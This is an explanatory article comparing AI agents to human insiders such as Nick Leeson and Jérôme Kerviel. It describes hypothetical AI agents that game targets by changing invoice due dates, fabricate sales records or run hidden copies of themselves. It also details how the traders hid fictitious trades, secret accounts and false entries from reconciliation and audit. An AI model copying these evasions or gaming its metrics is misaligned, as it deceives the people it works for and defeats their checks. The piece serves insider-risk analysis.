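# Rogue traders and long-running internal frauds as analogues of AI agents exploiting a host institution

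## What are rogue traders and embezzlers, and why compare them with AI?

Rogue traders and embezzlers are employees who use their employer's resources for purposes the employer has not authorised. A rogue trader takes unauthorised market positions on the employer's account and hides them. An embezzler steals money or property entrusted to them at work. Some of these people kept going for months and some for decades. They needed no capital, staff or premises of their own because the bank or company already had the money, the computer systems, the clerks who send payments out and a name that other firms trusted, and it kept supplying these until somebody found out.

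An outsider who wanted to place bets of the same size would first have to raise the money and find an exchange or broker willing to deal. An insider skips both steps. Here, "insider" means a person or system with legitimate access to an organisation's resources, usually one that misuses it, and "host institution" means the organisation. According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), the British government's authority on personnel security for many years used "insider" only for people who exploit their access or intend to. In 2023 it widened the definition to anyone with authorised access or knowledge, which makes every employee an insider.

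Access to a host institution's money let three rogue traders lose far more than they could have lost of their own. Nick Leeson at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS lost more than $10.5 billion between them, according to the journal article *Behavioural patterns in rogue trading*. Leeson lost £827 million, twice Barings' capital, according to *2020 hindsight* (2020), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

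### Acting for the firm and taking from it

The law article *Accounting for Greed* describes rogue traders as market professionals who buy or sell securities, commodities or derivatives without authority, often for the institution's own trading account. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else.) Scott Raeburn, a corporate treasurer writing for the Association of Corporate Treasurers, insists that lack of authority alone makes a trade rogue. The trade need not lose money or even be unwise. The trader is allowed to trade, but breaks the rules on how much, at what risk or in which instruments.

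If such a trade makes money, the profit goes on the firm's books. The trader may want a bonus or a promotion, or only to avoid admitting a loss, but all of these depend on the firm appearing to do well. So a rogue trader can believe, sometimes for years, that the hidden trades help the firm. An embezzler can hardly believe the same about stealing from it. When a bookkeeper pays a private mortgage with company cheques, each payment makes the firm poorer.

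Bank regulators make the same distinction. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for how much capital banks hold against losses, includes a table for sorting losses by cause in its *Standardised approach*. The table's "internal fraud" category covers acts intended to defraud, to misappropriate property or to get round the law or company policy, where at least one person inside the bank takes part. It has two parts. "Unauthorised activity" includes deliberately unreported transactions, unauthorised types of transaction and positions that someone has deliberately misvalued, while "theft and fraud" includes embezzlement, forgery and bribes. The classification of insider trading, which is dealing on confidential information, depends on whose account the employee used. It falls under theft and fraud if the trade was not on the firm's account, and under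 improper market practices, outside internal fraud, if it was.

The same standard requires banks to record when they became aware of a loss event and, where they can establish it, when the event began. Between those two dates, the host is losing money to something it does not know about.

Rogue trading and embezzlement can overlap, because a trader who hides a loss and then collects a bonus on the false result has also taken money from the employer. But the bonus is usually small compared with the loss, and it is a by-product of a scheme whose main transactions are all in the firm's name.

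### The trading terms

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), defines a futures contract in *Futures Market Basics* as an agreement to buy or sell something at a future date, with the price and amount fixed now. The CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* gives the example of a Kansas wheat farmer who sells futures before the harvest and so knows what price the crop will bring. Share-index futures, which matter most in the trading cases, work in much the same way, except that the two sides settle in cash.

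Suppose one contract covers 5,000 bushels of wheat at $6 a bushel, or $30,000. The buyer has a long position and gains if the price rises, making $1,000 at $6.20. The seller has a short position and loses the same amount. The seller need not own any wheat. As Mississippi State University Extension explains, the seller has sold only a promise to deliver, and can cancel it by buying the contract back before the delivery date.

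At the start, each side puts down margin, a deposit that secures the contract, rather than paying $30,000. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* distinguishes the initial margin, due when the position opens, from the maintenance margin, a floor below which the account must not fall. If these are $2,000 and $1,500, a trader who loses $1,000 on a 20-cent price move has only $1,000 left on deposit, and the broker issues a margin call for another $1,000 to restore the initial margin.

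In this example $2,000 controls $30,000 of wheat, so a trader can lose many times the deposit. Margin also means that the exchange soon demands cash to cover a futures loss, even if the trader has hidden the loss from everyone at the firm. Raeburn points out more generally that counterparties can see rogue trades even when colleagues cannot, and that the trades must eventually be settled. A rogue trader in futures therefore has to get the host institution to keep paying, and needs a false explanation for each payment.

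Arbitrage means buying and selling the same thing in two markets at once to profit from a difference in price. A trader might buy wheat at $6.00 a bushel on one exchange and sell it at $6.02 on another, keeping $100 per contract. Because the profit on each contract is small, arbitrage traders deal in large volumes. These volumes look safe because gains on one side of the trade offset losses on the other, so managers tend to watch the net figure. In the CFTC glossary's example of netting, a trader who is long $100 worth of corn and short $90 has a net exposure of $10.

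Now suppose the $90 sale is a fictitious trade, one that never happened and that the trader just typed into the system. The firm's records still show an exposure of $10, but the firm actually stands to gain or lose on the full $100. An arbitrage desk is a good place to hide a large bet because nobody there is surprised by large positions, as long as they appear to cancel out.

Banks guard against invented trades partly by having front-office staff make trades and separate back-office staff record, check and settle them. For example, when a trader agrees to buy ten contracts, a back-office clerk confirms the purchase with the seller and sends the money. At Barings, Leeson ran both offices, although the bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, according to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the British parliament.

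Keeping the two apart is an example of separation of duties, the rule that no one person both makes a transaction and records or checks it. In an ordinary company, the manager who approves an invoice cannot also release the payment, so a dishonest manager needs an accomplice, or at least a colleague who does not look closely.

Reconciliation is the comparison of two independent records of the same transactions to find differences, as when a shopkeeper checks the till roll against the bank statement. Futures markets do it routinely. If the seller reports a sale of 100 contracts and the buyer reports 10, the trade cannot clear, and the two sides must resolve the discrepancy and resubmit, as the CFTC glossary describes. A fictitious trade has no one on the other side, so checking it against an outsider's records should expose it. This works only if the records are independent, because someone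 who writes both can make them agree.

### AI agents and what firms let them touch

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and some independence. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* distinguishes agentic AI, which acts, from earlier generative AI, which produces content. Most current agents have a large language model at their core, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, the model only answers questions. In an agent, other software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as one to look up all unpaid invoices. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

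What an agent can do to a firm thus depends heavily on which tools and permissions the firm has given it. *AI agents behaving badly*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes agents that work with company files, emails and databases and make decisions. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that financial technology firms are also building payment cards for agents, which can authorize anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. It adds that an agent can stay within the card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. This is close to Raeburn's account of a rogue trade, in which the amount may be unremarkable but the trader lacks permission.

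The agent also doesn't need its own funds, only permission to draw on the company's money, and human insiders have started from the same position. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls the assumption that agents need their own funds the first mistake in thinking about them as corporate spenders. A company that gives one AI access to email, purchasing, the accounting system and the payment network abolishes the separation of duties. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that this can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity.

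Governments are also granting AI access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report that the US Department of War has AI models on its classified networks and an AI platform, GenAI.mil, with more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on that platform are cleared to work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Martin and Mercer think wide access is nearly unavoidable, because organisations choose AI over people partly for the volume of information it can process.

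Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of overdue invoices might change the due dates, so that the number falls even though no customer has paid. Misalignment doesn't require malice, or even anything much like a motive. It differs from a plain mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier after misreading an account number. Pistillo and colleagues count mistakes as another source of insider risk.

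The agent that alters due dates resembles a rogue trader because it delivers, in a sense, the result the firm asked for, but by means the firm would forbid. An agent that used the company's computers to run hidden copies of itself would be more like an embezzler, since the firm gets nothing from it. Developers train agents to complete tasks and firms deploy them to hit targets, and that pressure alone could produce misconduct like the trader's. Misconduct like the embezzler's requires the agent to pursue some goal apart from the work, so evidence for one kind of misconduct is not necessarily evidence for the other.

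### Who draws the comparison

Q McCallum's *Spotting and Avoiding ROT in Your Agentic AI* (2026), which the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted from McCallum's blog, makes the comparison most directly. ROT stands for "Rogue Operator Threat". McCallum chose "operator" over "agentic" because the danger applies to any automated system. Like a trader, an agent acts on behalf of a business and has room to operate independently. McCallum expects companies, in their hurry, to give agents more independence than the work needs and to supervise them too little.

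McCallum is more concerned with slow harm than with failures that people noticed as they happened, such as when agents deleted emails and wiped a production database. An agent might create records of sales orders that do not exist, and keep doing so until a budget review or an investor's inquiries force someone to check them. The article describes one large difference in scope from the trading scandals. Rogue traders work in investment banks, while companies in many industries will deploy agents, so there may be more incidents and more capital at risk.

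Others in finance have made the same comparison. Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk-software company CompatibL, argues in the Risk.net article *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant* that banks should watch advanced AI models as closely as they watch for rogue traders, fraudsters and hackers.

Two further works compare AI with insiders in general. Martin and Mercer, who come from personnel security and AI research respectively, define an insider as a person who abuses the access an organisation has entrusted to them in ways that could do harm. They argue that the definition works equally well for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, go further and call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. Their human examples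 include Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who passed counterintelligence to a foreign state, and Edward Snowden, who had access to classified files as a contractor. Neither case was about hidden losses or missing money, so the financial half of the comparison relies mainly on the records of the banks and companies that lost money.

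## How did Nick Leeson get Barings to pay for his hidden losses?

Nick Leeson moved to Singapore in 1992 to work for Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of Britain's oldest merchant bank, and started hiding losses within months. By the time he fled in February 1995, the losses came to more than twice the capital of the whole Barings group, and most of the cash that had kept his positions open had come from Barings itself. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in 1995, and inspectors working for Singapore's finance ministry reported a few months later. The two reports agree on how the fraud worked but differ on what Leeson's superiors knew.

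### The job Barings gave him

Leeson was authorised to arbitrage between two exchanges, which Barings called "switching". Futures on the Nikkei 225, the main index of Tokyo share prices, traded both in Osaka and on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX), and the two prices sometimes differed briefly. Leeson's job was to buy on the exchange with the lower price, sell an equal amount on the other, and hold both positions until the gap closed. He could also carry out clients' orders. He had no permission to bet on which way the market would go, and London never allowed him to sell options, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces much of the British report's evidence.

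Barings saw little danger in the business because the two sides were supposed to cancel out, so it set no limit on the size of either. The business also needed a lot of cash, because the exchanges settled trades on different systems and money could fall due in one city before it arrived from the other.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) describes this authorised business as camouflage. The positions ran across two countries and four subsidiaries, which Barings treated sometimes as clients and sometimes as part of the firm, and senior managers in London do not seem to have understood the margin rules. As a result, neither the large trading volumes nor the large requests for cash alarmed them.

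The large profits should have alarmed Barings' managers. If a simple, nearly riskless trade on open exchanges pays very well, competitors with more capital will copy it until it stops paying. Yet at one point the managers acknowledged that Leeson's arbitrage brought in over 60 per cent of their worldwide derivatives revenue. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the British inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". The managers also assumed that most of the money came from the Nikkei, but *Not Just One Man* gives the reported 1994 profits as $7.36 million on the Nikkei and $37.5 million on the equivalent trade in Japanese government bond futures.

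### Account 88888

A futures broker keeps an error account to hold mistaken trades until they are sorted out, for instance when a clerk buys for a client who wanted to sell. Leeson opened one in July 1992, numbered 88888, and had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports sent electronically to London. The Singapore office's system listed it as an error account, but SIMEX's system listed it as a client account belonging to Barings in London. Gleeson (1995) reported in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, citing a confidential study for Barings' administrators, that Leeson's own staff also believed the account was London's. Each office could therefore assume that someone else was responsible for checking it.

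Leeson also hid the paper statements for account 88888. The office printed two copies of every customer statement, a white one for the customer and a blue one for the files. He gave standing instructions to shred the blue copy for 88888 and bring him the white one.

Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003) describes three ways Leeson used the account, in its summary of a later High Court case. He booked his unauthorised bets there, moved positions he had failed to match into it at the end of the day, and altered the prices of legitimate trades so that the arbitrage looked profitable at the account's expense.

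For this last purpose, Leeson relied on cross-trades, in which one broker acts for both buyer and seller. SIMEX allowed them if the broker first called out the price on the trading floor and nobody else took it. Leeson crossed trades between account 88888 and the arbitrage accounts at the market price, as the rules required, and then had the settlements staff change the prices in the office's records.

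On 26 January 1995, for example, 88888 bought 16,276 Nikkei contracts at 18,210 from the arbitrage account of Barings' Japanese securities business. The office's books recorded this as a series of smaller trades at an average of 18,378. Each index point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the arbitrage account appeared to have made an extra ¥1.37 billion, roughly $14 million, and 88888 bore the cost. Leeson also entered some trades that had never taken place. The back-office staff went along with this because they took their orders from him.

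London thus received reports of steady profits. *Not Just One Man* sets them beside the true results from the British inquiry:

| Period | Profit reported (£m) | Actual result (£m) | Cumulative loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| January–February 1995 | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

Accountants and auditors look hardest at balances on particular dates, so Leeson needed account 88888 to be near zero only on those dates. At the end of September 1992 he got Barings in London to send a payment that arrived on 1 October, and recorded it as received on 30 September. From February 1993 he had false entries made at most month ends and reversed the next day. This was enough to defeat a competent audit procedure, as the High Court later held that the auditors could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance had no open positions.

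### Where the cash came from

Leeson could hide losses in the books with false entries, but SIMEX required real money as margin. At first he used money from customers. SIMEX's rules required his office to collect considerably more margin from them than it had to pass on to the exchange, and he used the difference to fund his own positions. According to Gleeson, Leeson also reduced the margin that SIMEX's software calculated by offsetting the positions in account 88888 against opposite ones belonging to Barings' Japanese business when he reported to the exchange.

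Leeson raised more money by selling options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, the strike, and a put option gives its buyer the right to sell at that price. The seller collects a fee, the premium, immediately, but has to pay out later if the market moves past the strike. Leeson mostly sold calls and puts in pairs with the same strike, known as straddles. Suppose a trader sells a straddle on the Nikkei at a strike of 19,000 and collects premiums worth 1,000 index points. If the index ends at 19,300, the trader pays the call's holder 300 points and keeps 700. If it ends at 17,000, the trader pays the put's holder 2,000 points, for a net loss of 1,000, and would lose another point for each point the index fell below that.

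Selling options helped Leeson hide the deficit because buyers paid the premium at once. He credited it to account 88888, where it reduced or cancelled the accumulated loss at some reporting dates. Any losses on the options might come months later, or never if the Nikkei stayed calm. In November and December 1994 alone, he sold 34,400 options.

By early 1994 Leeson needed more than these sources could supply, so he began asking Barings' securities company in London for US dollars that he did not tie to any particular customer, and the company sent the money. By the end of 1994 the London and Tokyo offices had advanced a total of $354 million to Singapore, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months.

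The requests were implausible. From November 1994 they usually came as a round sum, half of it supposedly for clients' positions and half for Barings' own. Clients and the bank would have had to owe identical margin on most days, which the British inquiry thought impossible. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer in London, told the inquiry that the split had made him distrust the figures, but that he had put it down to "poor book-keeping and sloppy treasury management". When Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, looked into the breakdown in February 1995, he found that a clerk in Singapore had started from the day's total and invented figures that added up to it.

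Barings staff in London could have checked the requests without Leeson's help, since they had access to SIMEX's margin formula. Instead, treasury staff assumed that any sum they could not match to a client belonged to the Japanese arbitrage business, which got its funding elsewhere. Gleeson gives the unmatched sum as £22 million at the end of 1993 and £306 million on 24 February 1995.

### What happened to the checks

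Barings also explained the largest of these payments internally as loans to clients who had not yet paid their own margin. On that view, it had lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, according to Chancellor Kenneth Clarke's remarks to parliament in Hansard. The credit committee, which judged whether borrowers could repay, never formally considered these advances. Barings set no limit for any one client, and the credit department does not seem to have known who the clients were. The Singapore office had only one outside client of its own, the Tokyo branch of a French bank.

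The internal auditors came closest to stopping Leeson in August 1994, when the hidden loss already exceeded £100 million. They called his control of both the trading and back offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and wanted him to stop supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the banks. Simon Jones, the operations manager in Singapore, told them that Leeson would stop at once, but Leeson kept doing all of these things. Managers thought there was too little work for a full-time risk manager in Singapore, and an executive they later asked to supervise the back office declined to go.

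In 2003 the High Court found that one person often ran both the front and back offices at small Singapore brokers, and that this added only minimally to the risk of unauthorised trading. But the court was considering what an outside auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993. Leeson probably could not have rewritten the prices or shredded the statements without control of the back office.

Barings used what it called matrix management, in which an employee answers to a local manager for administration and to a product head elsewhere for the business. Leeson had bosses in Singapore, London and possibly Tokyo. James Bax, who ran the region from Singapore, believed Leeson answered to London on trading. Mary Walz in London thought Fernando Gueler in Tokyo oversaw Leeson day to day, but Gueler said he had heard in October 1994 that Leeson would report to London. Human Factors 101's *Barings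 Bank* quotes the British report's finding that no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities between October 1993 and 1 January 1995.

SIMEX was outside Barings but could see account 88888. On 5 January 1995 it asked about a margin shortfall on the account, for which reported figures range from $80 million to $116 million. Leeson was away, and nobody else in his office could explain it. SIMEX complained in a letter to Jones on 11 January, adding that Barings seemed to be financing a customer's margin, which the exchange's rules forbade. Jones let Leeson draft the answer, and the London managers did not get a copy of SIMEX's letter. *Barings knew of Leeson account* (Eisenhammer, 1995) reported that the bank's risk committee did not discuss 88888 in January or February. SIMEX did not pursue its complaint either. Singapore's inspectors concluded that the exchange could have spotted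 signs of irregularities, according to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*.

Two firms of external auditors also had a chance to discover the losses. Deloitte & Touche audited the Singapore company for 1992 and 1993, and the High Court found it negligent on two points. It had accepted the payment made on 1 October 1992 as a September payment, and it had not investigated why the company held less margin from customers in 1993 than SIMEX owed it, when under the rules it should have held more. The difference was security for trades that weren't made for any customer.

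Coopers & Lybrand took over the audit for 1994 and judged the controls satisfactory, but in January 1995 it found that about $75 million was missing, apparently owed by an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg. Leeson had invented the debt to cover the year-end shortfall in account 88888, and he produced a forged confirmation of it. Coopers told senior managers. Eisenhammer reports in *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* that at meetings on 8 and 13 February they were told that the missing money was due to an "operational error", a payment sent to the wrong party. Even an error of that size would have been a reason to examine the Singapore books.

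The Bank of England supervised the Barings group. Banks had to notify it in advance of any exposure above 25 per cent of their capital, but in 1993 it gave Barings an "informal concession" with no upper limit, and took almost two years to reimpose the rule. The British inquiry called the concession an error of judgment, but could not determine whether the delay had contributed to the collapse. According to Hansard, Lord Eatwell, a Labour peer, complained in the House of Lords that supervisors had not visited Barings in three years.

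### January and February 1995

Barings could probably still have survived if the losses had been discovered at the start of 1995. The hidden loss was then £208 million, and the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. Shortly before the British report appeared, Eisenhammer wrote that paper losses on the options had already made the bank technically bankrupt by that point, but the published figures fit better with the view that it could have survived.

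Leeson's straddles depended on the Nikkei staying between about 19,000 and 20,000. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January, and the index ended the week at 18,950. Selling futures would have reduced the risk, but that Friday Leeson bought 10,814 contracts for account 88888, which until then had held no net position in Nikkei futures. *Not Just One Man* suggests that he may have thought the market had overreacted, or may have hoped that heavy buying would push the index back up and rescue the options.

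The following Monday the Nikkei fell 1,000 points. Leeson kept buying, as traders with a hidden loss often do, and by 22 February he held more than 60,000 contracts. By the end he had also sold Japanese government bond futures equal to 85 per cent of all open contracts for March delivery. Osaka published its members' positions every week, so competitors could see how much Barings had bought there. Many assumed, as Barings itself did, that it had sold a matching amount elsewhere. On 24 February its managers thought Barings was short 30,112 Nikkei contracts on SIMEX, when it was actually long 21,928.

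In early February Leeson had briefly won back everything he had lost since New Year, but then every market he was in turned against him. Davis's *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss* (1995) puts his losses over the last three weeks at £547 million, including £278 million in five days and £144 million in one day. The Reserve Bank of Australia attributes a quarter of the eventual gross loss to a single day, a larger share than Davis's figure implies, possibly because it counts losses before offsetting gains. On either count, a monthly report would have come too late.

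By this time people from London were in Singapore asking questions. Hawes had arrived around 6 February. On 23 February Leeson left the office after colleagues pressed him about the accounts, and he fled the country that night. The next day Peter Baring told the Bank of England that Barings faced ruin.

The Bank of England spent the weekend looking for rescuers while the loss was still growing. On Saturday, investigators in Singapore found open option contracts worth at least another £200 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *The final bid to save Barings*. No one would take on positions with unlimited potential losses, and Barings went into administration on the evening of Sunday 26 February. Closing out the trades raised the total loss from £827 million to £927 million. The Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

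### What the inquiries could not settle

The British inquiry could not establish why Leeson did it or whether he had help. He declined to co-operate, and legal obstacles kept the inquiry from many of the Singapore documents and witnesses. The Governor of the Bank of England said there was no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally, The Herald reported. That is true of the trading itself, but he stood to receive a bonus of £450,000 for 1994, up from £130,000 the year before. He said from prison that he had wanted to protect his colleagues' bonuses. These were at stake, since Davis (1995) calculated in *Barings brought down by old-style approach* that his losses would have cut the group's 1994 profit before bonuses and tax from £204.8 million to £19.8 million.

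In a later account in Treasury Today, Leeson said he expected to be discovered within two days and grew confident when he wasn't. He has always maintained that he wanted to conceal the losses and win them back. According to this account, he once recovered from a hidden loss of £6 million by doubling his trades. That could have happened between year-ends, since the British figures show only that he was behind at the end of each year.

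The Singapore inspectors had better access to the local office and were much harder on the managers. They wrote of "institutional incompetence", according to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*, and alleged a cover-up. They believed that Bax and Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, had played down the $75 million gap and discouraged independent investigation of it. Both men denied this, but the inspectors did not accept their denials, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. The inspectors thought the group could probably have avoided collapse as late as February 1995 if managers had acted on the warnings.

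They also doubted that senior managers could have been ignorant of 88888 unless they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". Barings staff found the account within hours of concluding that Leeson had fled, even though their papers were incomplete. Leeson had taken the account out of the trading reports, but *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* notes that details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades still went to Barings' securities company in London every day. This is good evidence that anyone who looked would have found the account, but weaker evidence that somebody had looked and kept quiet.

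Singapore's authorities later decided they had insufficient grounds to charge Bax, Jones or two others they had investigated. Leeson, whom a Singapore court sentenced to six and a half years in prison, was the only person prosecuted at that point, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bax escapes Barings prosecution*.

In 2003 the High Court reduced the damages Deloitte had to pay because Barings' managers were partly to blame. It cut them by half for the earliest losses and by 80 per cent for those of early 1994. It held Deloitte not liable for losses after April 1994, because the judge found that by then managers in London had been sending Leeson dollars for long enough that they should have investigated where the money was going.

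## How did Jérôme Kerviel hide positions of €49 billion?

In the first weeks of January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, bet €49 billion on a rise in European share prices. His whole desk was allowed a net exposure of €125 million. Like Leeson, he worked in a business where large trades normally cancelled each other out. But he had no authority over the back office, which recorded and checked his trades, so he had to get false entries past its staff.

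The fullest account of how Kerviel hid his positions is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), written by the bank's own inspectors. They had the trading records, but the bank was also a party to the criminal case and had reason to stress Kerviel's cunning. The *Jugement* (2010) of the Tribunal de Grande Instance de Paris gives a second account, drawn partly from what Kerviel and his managers told investigators. The two accounts agree on most of the mechanics, and Kerviel admitted entering false trades. France's highest court upheld his conviction but threw out the €4.9 billion in damages, according to JURIST's *France top court jails ‘rogue trader’ Kerviel, overturns fine* (2014). Paris appeal judges rejected his claim that his superiors knew, according to Bloomberg's *Kerviel, Who Lost $5.6 Billion Trading, Loses $520,000 Case*.

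### The desk and its limit

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000. He worked first in the middle office, which passes trades from the front office to the back office, and then as a trader's assistant. By the time he became a trader in January 2005, he knew which checks the bank ran on a trade and when it ran them.

Kerviel dealt mainly in turbo warrants, which are options that banks sell to the public and that expire if the price of a share or index touches a set level, called the barrier. When a customer bought a turbo that would gain from a rise in the DAX, the main German share index, the bank could buy DAX futures to cover what it might owe.

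From July 2007 Kerviel also traded turbos issued by rival banks. Suppose the DAX stands at 7,520, and a rival's turbo with a strike and barrier of 7,500 costs 20 points. The trader buys the turbo and sells a DAX future at 7,520. If the index opens the next morning at 7,400, below the barrier, the turbo becomes worthless. The trader loses 20 points on it but makes 120 on the future. If the index rises, the turbo gains roughly what the future loses. These trades gave Kerviel an ordinary reason to trade index futures in large numbers.

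The €125 million limit, which the bank had raised from €75 million in January 2007, applied to the exposure that remained after offsetting trades. There was no limit on the size of the positions themselves.

### Three kinds of false entry

A bank's records show an open position both as an exposure to further price moves and as a profit or loss so far. Kerviel hid both by recording a fictitious trade in the opposite direction. If he sold 1,000 DAX futures, he could record a fake purchase of 1,000, and an equal false gain would offset any loss on the real contracts.

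Société Générale counted 947 fictitious trades of this kind, which Kerviel later cancelled. The count is approximate, and the inspectors thought they might have missed some. In 358 of the trades, the field for the other party was blank. Kerviel disputed all of these, and the inspectors conceded that a few might be typing errors.

After Kerviel closed a real position, he only had to hide the profit or loss. A single false trade would have created a new exposure, so he entered a false purchase and a false sale of the same quantity at different, unrealistic prices. In one pair, dated 1 March 2007, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company Solarworld at €63 and selling them at €53. The €10 difference produced a false loss of €22,665,000, which offset a real gain. The inspectors found 115 entries of this type.

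Kerviel's third method was to enter false provisions. A provision is an accounting correction for cases where the bank's software has valued a position wrongly. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter provisions, but the system did not stop traders from doing so. Provisions rarely exceeded €1 million, but the inspectors attributed at least nine, between €63 million and €1.49 billion, to the fraud, although they could not match six of them exactly to a hidden profit. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so a false one could stay in place for days or weeks before Kerviel had to remove it.

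The inspectors' figures for one of his main portfolios show how closely he matched the false trades to the real ones:

| Month in 2007 | Real result (€m) | Effect of false trades (€m) | Reported result (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −15.70 | +16.31 | 0.60 |
| February | +44.97 | −44.00 | 0.97 |
| March | −27.81 | +29.25 | 1.44 |

The Solarworld loss makes up about half of February's false total, although the trades were dated March. In March the entry reversed, and the false gain helped to cover a real loss. To anyone who saw only the last column, the business would have looked small and steadily growing.

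### Trades that nobody would confirm yet

No counterparty would confirm a fictitious trade, so Kerviel chose types of trade that the bank would not check for some time, and cancelled each one before the check was due.

Some of the fake trades Kerviel used to hide his positions had a deferred start date. If a trader records a purchase of shares on 1 June for settlement on 10 July, the back office does not ask the other party to confirm it until about five days before settlement. Kerviel could cancel the trade on 3 July, before that request, and enter a new one with a later date.

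For other trades, he named a placeholder as the counterparty, such as "pending", which traders legitimately used when a new client was not yet in the database. Futures trades marked this way counted in the front office's risk figures but stayed in a holding file and never reached the back office. He also recorded trades with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank. Trades within the group needed no confirmation, and accountants compared the two sets of books only once a month.

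### From hidden losses to hidden gains

Kerviel's first large unauthorised position was a bet in July 2005 that shares in the insurer Allianz would fall. The bank put its size at about €10 million, and Kerviel put it at €15 million. The shares fell after the London bombings, and he made €500,000. His manager learned that he had held the position overnight and reprimanded him informally. The bank's inspectors wrote that the manager missed the false trades that had concealed the position, but Kerviel testified that his superiors discovered those too. His superiors excluded the profit from his bonus but raised the amount he could bet within a day from €1 million to €5 million.

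Kerviel's hidden share positions reached about €140 million in August 2006. In January 2007 he began making much larger bets that the DAX would fall. His short position in futures was €850 million on 24 January, €5.6 billion at the end of March and €28 billion at the end of June. The market kept rising, and by July he was hiding an unrealised loss of more than €2 billion.

The American subprime mortgage crisis rescued him by sending shares down that summer. He closed the position in August with a profit of about €500 million. In September he began building another short position, which reached €30 billion by the end of October, and he made roughly another €1 billion on it. On 31 December 2007 he had almost no open index futures and a hidden profit of nearly €1.5 billion.

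For the last five months of 2007, Kerviel was mostly hiding gains. He declared trading profits of €43 million for the year, or €55 million with sales margins. He could not declare the rest, because a profit of €1.5 billion would have revealed the size of his bets as surely as a loss of that size. He told investigators he had thought the sum too large to report. He had earlier told his managers he was saving it to meet future profit targets.

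He also treated the hidden profit as a cushion for the next bet. He decided how much to risk in January 2008 using value at risk, in his case an estimate of the loss that a position should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. He put this at €1.2 billion for €50 billion of futures held for ten days, so he thought the hidden profit covered him. Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran the investment bank, told investigators that a test of severe market conditions showed a possible loss of more than €7 billion on Kerviel's positions, compared with €700 million for the whole of Société Générale.

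The bank found no sign that Kerviel had embezzled anything. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), he received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, and for 2007 he asked for €600,000 and obtained €300,000. Part of the profit behind the 2007 bonus came from the hidden positions. Of the €25 million he declared from trading on the bank's own account, the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to his authorised trading in rivals' turbos.

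### Why the checks did not stop him

Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and from 12 January to 1 April nobody supervised the desk directly. Kerviel's hidden futures position grew to more than €5 billion in that time. The desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading book.

The new manager had no trading experience. He checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, but this check could not reveal the fraud because the false trades had already reduced the net figure. He did not regularly review the day's trades or the breakdown of profits. The inspectors thought that regularly reviewing either one would have exposed the fraud, and they blamed the manager's superior for giving him little help.

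Elsewhere in the bank, the inspectors found very few cases where control staff had broken a procedure. Between June 2006 and January 2008, these staff exchanged e-mails about anomalies in Kerviel's trades on 74 occasions that the inspectors could identify. The inspectors linked 39 of these occasions directly to the fraud and another 25 indirectly. When a clerk asked Kerviel about a discrepancy, he cancelled or changed the trade, which removed the discrepancy. The procedures required the clerk to clear the discrepancy, but not to find out whether the trade had ever existed.

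Staff noticed some striking anomalies. In May 2007 one team found a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and those of ClickOptions, and accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. In July another team found a €7 billion trade with a placeholder instead of a named counterparty. Kerviel varied the type of false trade, so questions came from different departments and he seldom had to satisfy the same person repeatedly. Staff told their managers about anomalies, even very large ones, only when a procedure required it.

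Warning signs were also easy to mistake for routine events. The market-risk department raised 25 of the 74 alerts, but blamed them on recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems. The desk often exceeded its limit for reasons that seemed ordinary, and Kerviel claimed in court that it was over the limit 70 per cent of the time.

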